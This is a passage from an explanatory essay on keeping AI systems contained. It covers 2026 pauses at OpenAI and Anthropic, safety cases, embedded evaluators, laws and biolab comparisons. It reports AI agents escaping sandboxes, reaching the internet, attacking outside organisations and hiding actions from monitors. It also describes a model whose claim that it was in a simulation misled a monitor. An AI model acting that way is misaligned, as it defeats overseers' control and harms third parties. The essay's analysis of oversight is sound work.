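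Events at other organisations fit the theories in different ways. AISI moved closer to an accident without loosening its containment, because its practice stayed the same while its models became more dangerous. OpenAI's staff let tests continue after an alert in June because they traced the alert to a cybersecurity exercise. This is closer to Vaughan's account of people explaining a warning away, but a misjudgement under time pressure would look similar from outside. Neither case shows the years of repeated acceptance that Vaughan documented. Approval fatigue can produce a similar change in one person within an afternoon.

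### The cost of isolation in daily work

Isolation also causes small delays, which people notice much more often than its benefits. If the membrane firm's engineers lose two hours whenever someone has to carry in a software update, and this happens three times a week, they lose about 300 hours a year. Those hours appear on their timesheets, but nobody can tell when isolation has prevented an accident.

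The part of Anthropic's Cowork that directs the agent used to run inside a virtual machine, which sometimes failed to start. Anthropic moved that part outside the virtual machine so that Claude could help the user find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic says that the move had "minimal security impact".

Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. These are programs that run on the user's computer and let Claude use other software, such as a database. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to it could break them. Some had to run outside anyway to communicate with other programs on the computer. Anthropic now treats connectors like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow.

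Each change solved a problem, and the second made the connectors easier to inspect. But each also left more software outside the strongest barrier. Anthropic supports its claim of minimal impact by explaining how the design works, which is weaker evidence than a test in which the same attackers try to break both versions.

If the membrane firm's sealed system often fails to start, the firm could keep more of its isolation by putting a simple program outside the system that only reports the error and restarts the machine. That program wouldn't need to contain an AI model or be able to run commands for one. It would be less helpful than Claude, but an attacker could do much less with it.

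### What pushes the other way

Liability gives a firm a financial reason to keep its AI system isolated, but a weaker one if the firm can't pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose isolation costs the membrane firm £1 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a poisoning that does £500 million of damage, from 1% to 0.5%. Isolation then prevents £2.5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth the cost if the firm has to pay for all the damage. But if the firm owns only £100 million, it can't lose more than that. Isolation then saves it only £500,000 a year in expected payments, so dropping it is cheaper. Liability is weaker still when harm takes ten years to appear and victims struggle to prove which product caused it.

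Customers can also punish a careless company, but only for failures they find out about. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Customers don't always want stronger isolation, either. Cowork's virtual machine shut out customers' monitoring software, and a company whose rules require such monitoring may find a more isolated product harder to buy than a less isolated one.

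A strong barrier can also make a system more useful, because people can let it do more without watching. Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without anyone approving each action. The membrane firm can let its sealed system run simulations overnight, including ones of membranes that nobody should build. This gives the firm a reason to maintain the barrier even if it never faces a lawsuit.

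However, the firm can easily cancel out the extra safety. If the barrier stops nine out of ten harmful actions but the firm lets the system take ten times as many actions unsupervised, as many harmful actions get through as without the barrier. Fewer people are also watching when the barrier fails. The argument also applies only to tasks the system can finish inside the barrier. Once the firm wants the system to order chemicals or run the workshop, the barrier again obstructs the work.

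## Commitments, audits and laws meant to keep containment in place

The membrane firm can promise its customers and the water authority that its system will stay sealed, but the promise means little if a manager can drop it in the tenth week without anyone outside noticing. To judge an arrangement for holding a firm to such a promise, we need to know whether it requires containment at all, who checks, and what the firm loses by loosening containment. In 2026, most arrangements for AI companies were weak on at least one of these points.

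### Pauses that the companies ended themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several kinds of work between July and September 2026, after AI agents got out of test environments. Much of this work was reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, often while it uses tools. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and news reports.

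| What stopped | What came before resuming | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research tasks in which models could run code or reach the internet | Staff judged each task safe under new controls | In stages; some were still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Tougher research environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller trial runs and new safety and security requirements | 28 August |
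| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | A live monitor, stronger sandboxes and rules for outside testers | By 31 August |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments | A live monitor, plus manual review for some | Mostly by 31 August |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | Attacks on its own defences, repairs and the removal of internet access | 1 October |

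Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than pause for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On this view, the standard matters more than the length of the pause. But most of the conditions in the table describe tasks, such as adding a monitor, and none gives a result that an outsider could check, such as a maximum rate of escapes.

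*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, criticizes companies' policies for generally letting work resume once risk is "reduced to an acceptable level" without defining acceptable. The closest answer it found was Alaga and Schuett's proposal that a developer meet a higher standard to resume than the one that made it stop, but that proposal doesn't specify what counts as adequate for each capability.

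Under such a rule, the membrane firm might stop work after any escape in a test and resume only after 300 escape attempts in a row had failed. That would give it 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. This result would apply only to attackers no better than those in the test, so the firm would need to repeat the test with each more capable system.

OpenAI did something like this in September, though without publishing a pass mark. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. After repairs, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that take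 some effort.

That judgement also came from OpenAI, the company that wanted to resume training. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

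Some changes have outlasted the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of use. A central service called Control Room must also authorise each task before a model can respond. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the service can stop a task within 35 seconds, and that if it fails, frontier research models stop responding until it recovers. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. This makes it harder for a hurried team to loosen containment casually, because the team has to get approval first, but OpenAI's leaders can still change the rule.

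Anthropic's new rules for outside testers may have more force, because Anthropic can presumably refuse its models to a tester who ignores them. Under these rules, testers who run unreleased models with reduced safeguards should normally use a sandbox with no internet access and confirm before every test that it is sealed. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved. Nobody has the same power over Anthropic, and its internal checks have not always worked. Before the July disclosures, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

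OpenAI applied one written commitment, its Preparedness Framework, before the model concerned had caused any known harm. The framework requires safeguards during development, not only at release, for models with "Critical" capabilities (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI, 2025). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, its next model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI slowed development and voluntarily told the US government about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework therefore worked as intended, but OpenAI wrote it, ran the tests and interpreted the results.

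### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Unlike a checklist, a safety case has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, so critics can challenge that reasoning.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. An inability argument has to hold even if the system is running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Containment matters most to a developer who can't make an inability argument and has to rely on control.

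On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The documents would cover alignment training (teaching the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. For containment, developers would use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service the model could access, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity.

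As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Newly discovered flaws that might invalidate the case trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

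Giving each reviewer a veto is much safer than a majority vote if the reviewers think independently. But these reviewers all work for a company that earns money from new models, and a veto helps only if someone uses it. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify it. OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't cover staff using a finished model inside the company. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

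The containment part of the membrane firm's safety case might begin with the claim that, over the next year, nothing will leave the system except one checked file of at most 1 megabyte a week. The firm would then break this claim into smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The room has no connection to the outside | An inspector traces every cable and scans for radio signals each Monday | A new device that nobody recorded |
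| The export device can't exceed its limit | Engineers try to send 2 megabytes, and then a second file | Somebody installs a faster device |
| People carry nothing else out | Two people log and search everything that leaves the room | A contractor takes a broken disk away for repair |
| Nothing carries over to the next week | Staff compare all storage with a clean copy | A cache that is missing from the inventory |
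| If a barrier fails, staff stop the system within ten minutes | Unannounced drills, some of them at night | A monitor that the system can mislead |

The main claim holds only if the first four are all true. If the firm is 99% confident in each, it can count on only 96% confidence in all four. The fifth limits the damage if one of the others is false, but it is easy to overrate. After the July incidents, Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's records after the event and found that they would have missed the worst of the company's cases. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that reasoning. The membrane firm should therefore run some of its drills with a system that offers convincing excuses.

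The dissent report would concentrate on the right-hand column. Its author might ask who repairs the disks, and the firm might realise it had never considered this. The case would also lapse whenever the firm changed something the case relies on, such as the model or the export device. If the manager wanted a second file in the tenth week, he would have to rewrite the main claim and get every reviewer to approve it, which is harder than asking a tired gatekeeper.

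All this concerns only what leaves the room. The firm would need a separate argument that water filtered through the membrane is safe to drink, with different evidence and probably a different critic.

### Assessors inside the companies

A safety case is more convincing if someone outside the company has tried to find flaws in it. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, and Transluce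 will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. All four projects matter if containment fails, but as outlined, none focuses mainly on the sandbox itself.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

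Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Von Arx's objection seems right for containment in particular, because OpenAI's staff had noticed agents using the internet weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and an assessor would most likely have heard about it from someone not on an approved list.

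Anthropic has given METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's incidents. METR can examine records from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. The investigation helped uncover a fourth incident, from January, before METR had reported anything. Anthropic found it in records that its own search had missed, while assembling material for METR. Anthropic also withdrew its initial claim that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

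None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a training run. Assessors can embarrass a company, which may be enough to make it stop the run if their reports arrive before the run ends.

Donald Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord adds little power to stop anything, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it gave OpenAI a reason to act, since OpenAI cites it in explaining the November agreements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Such a body could supply the pass marks that the pauses lacked.

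### Laws and internal testing

Laws have penalties, but they cover less than one might expect of what a company does with a model before release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, goes further than most. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess those internal risks.

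The law doesn't specify how strong the containment must be. A company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and the EU, covers its released models and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. For internal models, the risk is that they circumvent oversight.

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. The attack caused no death or injury, so it doesn't count as a reportable loss of control. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and whether the attack meets each of these conditions is open to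 argument.

The state can also sue. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit takes years and comes after the harm, but OpenAI can't end it by declaring its new safeguards adequate.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Two other Californian bills from 2025 deal with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their models, while AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The membrane firm's customers have reason to be wary of SB 813, because a firm that picks its certifier has a reason to pick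 a lenient one, and the certificate would then weaken the customers' case in court. AB 1405 wouldn't stop firms from picking lenient certifiers, but it would give people a way to complain about them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply comes closer to requiring containment than the American laws do. It treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat and lists sandboxes among the protections. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, within five days.

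However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's development, but a model that a company never sells and uses only for its own research may fall outside both. Most of the duties in these laws begin when a model is about to reach customers, but most of the escapes reported in 2026 happened earlier, in training or testing. In at least one other case, a model got round its sandbox during internal use at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*.

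On 1 December, OpenAI called for stronger common rules, including shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. OpenAI argued that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, and complained that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage without it knowing whether other companies were as strict. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Its main measure would be how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's published figures come from internal software that outsiders can't check.

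### How biological laboratories do it

American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The agency inspects the laboratory before granting or renewing a registration, which lasts at most three years. The laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately and file a written report within seven days. The agency can suspend the registration, after which the laboratory can't legally continue the work. Laboratories must meet these containment requirements before they start, even for research that will never become a product.

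Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) found that laboratories filed 727 reports under these rules between 2004 and 2010. Of these, 88 were of possible losses and 639 were of possible releases, or nearly two possible releases a week. Investigators confirmed only one loss, of a package in transit, and 11 infections among laboratory workers. Most of the release reports were therefore of mishaps, such as a spill or a torn glove, that infected nobody. Laboratories have to report these too, so regulators learn which precautions are weakening.

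AI companies have published numbers too. Anthropic counts four incidents, California alleges 80 at OpenAI, and OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These figures measure different things, so they can't be added up. There is also no common rule on what a company must report when an agent escapes its sandbox without harming anyone, so a company that searches its records thoroughly looks worse than one that doesn't.

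The laboratory system has also failed. In 2015, the US Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been sending out live anthrax spores for more than a decade, to nearly 200 laboratories in all. Staff had irradiated the spores to kill them and tested samples before release, but some spores survived and the tests missed them. The anthrax left in approved packages, not through a breach in physical containment. An inspector who checked only the membrane firm's cables and locks could miss a bad design in the same way.

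The inspectors of high-containment laboratories are not fully independent either. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out in 2017 that the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run some of these laboratories themselves and so regulate their own colleagues. Still, a laboratory that refuses inspection can lose its registration. In AI, few people outside the companies know enough about the systems to inspect them. Staff at METR and Redwood do, but they work at the companies by invitation, and a company that sends them away can continue training its models.
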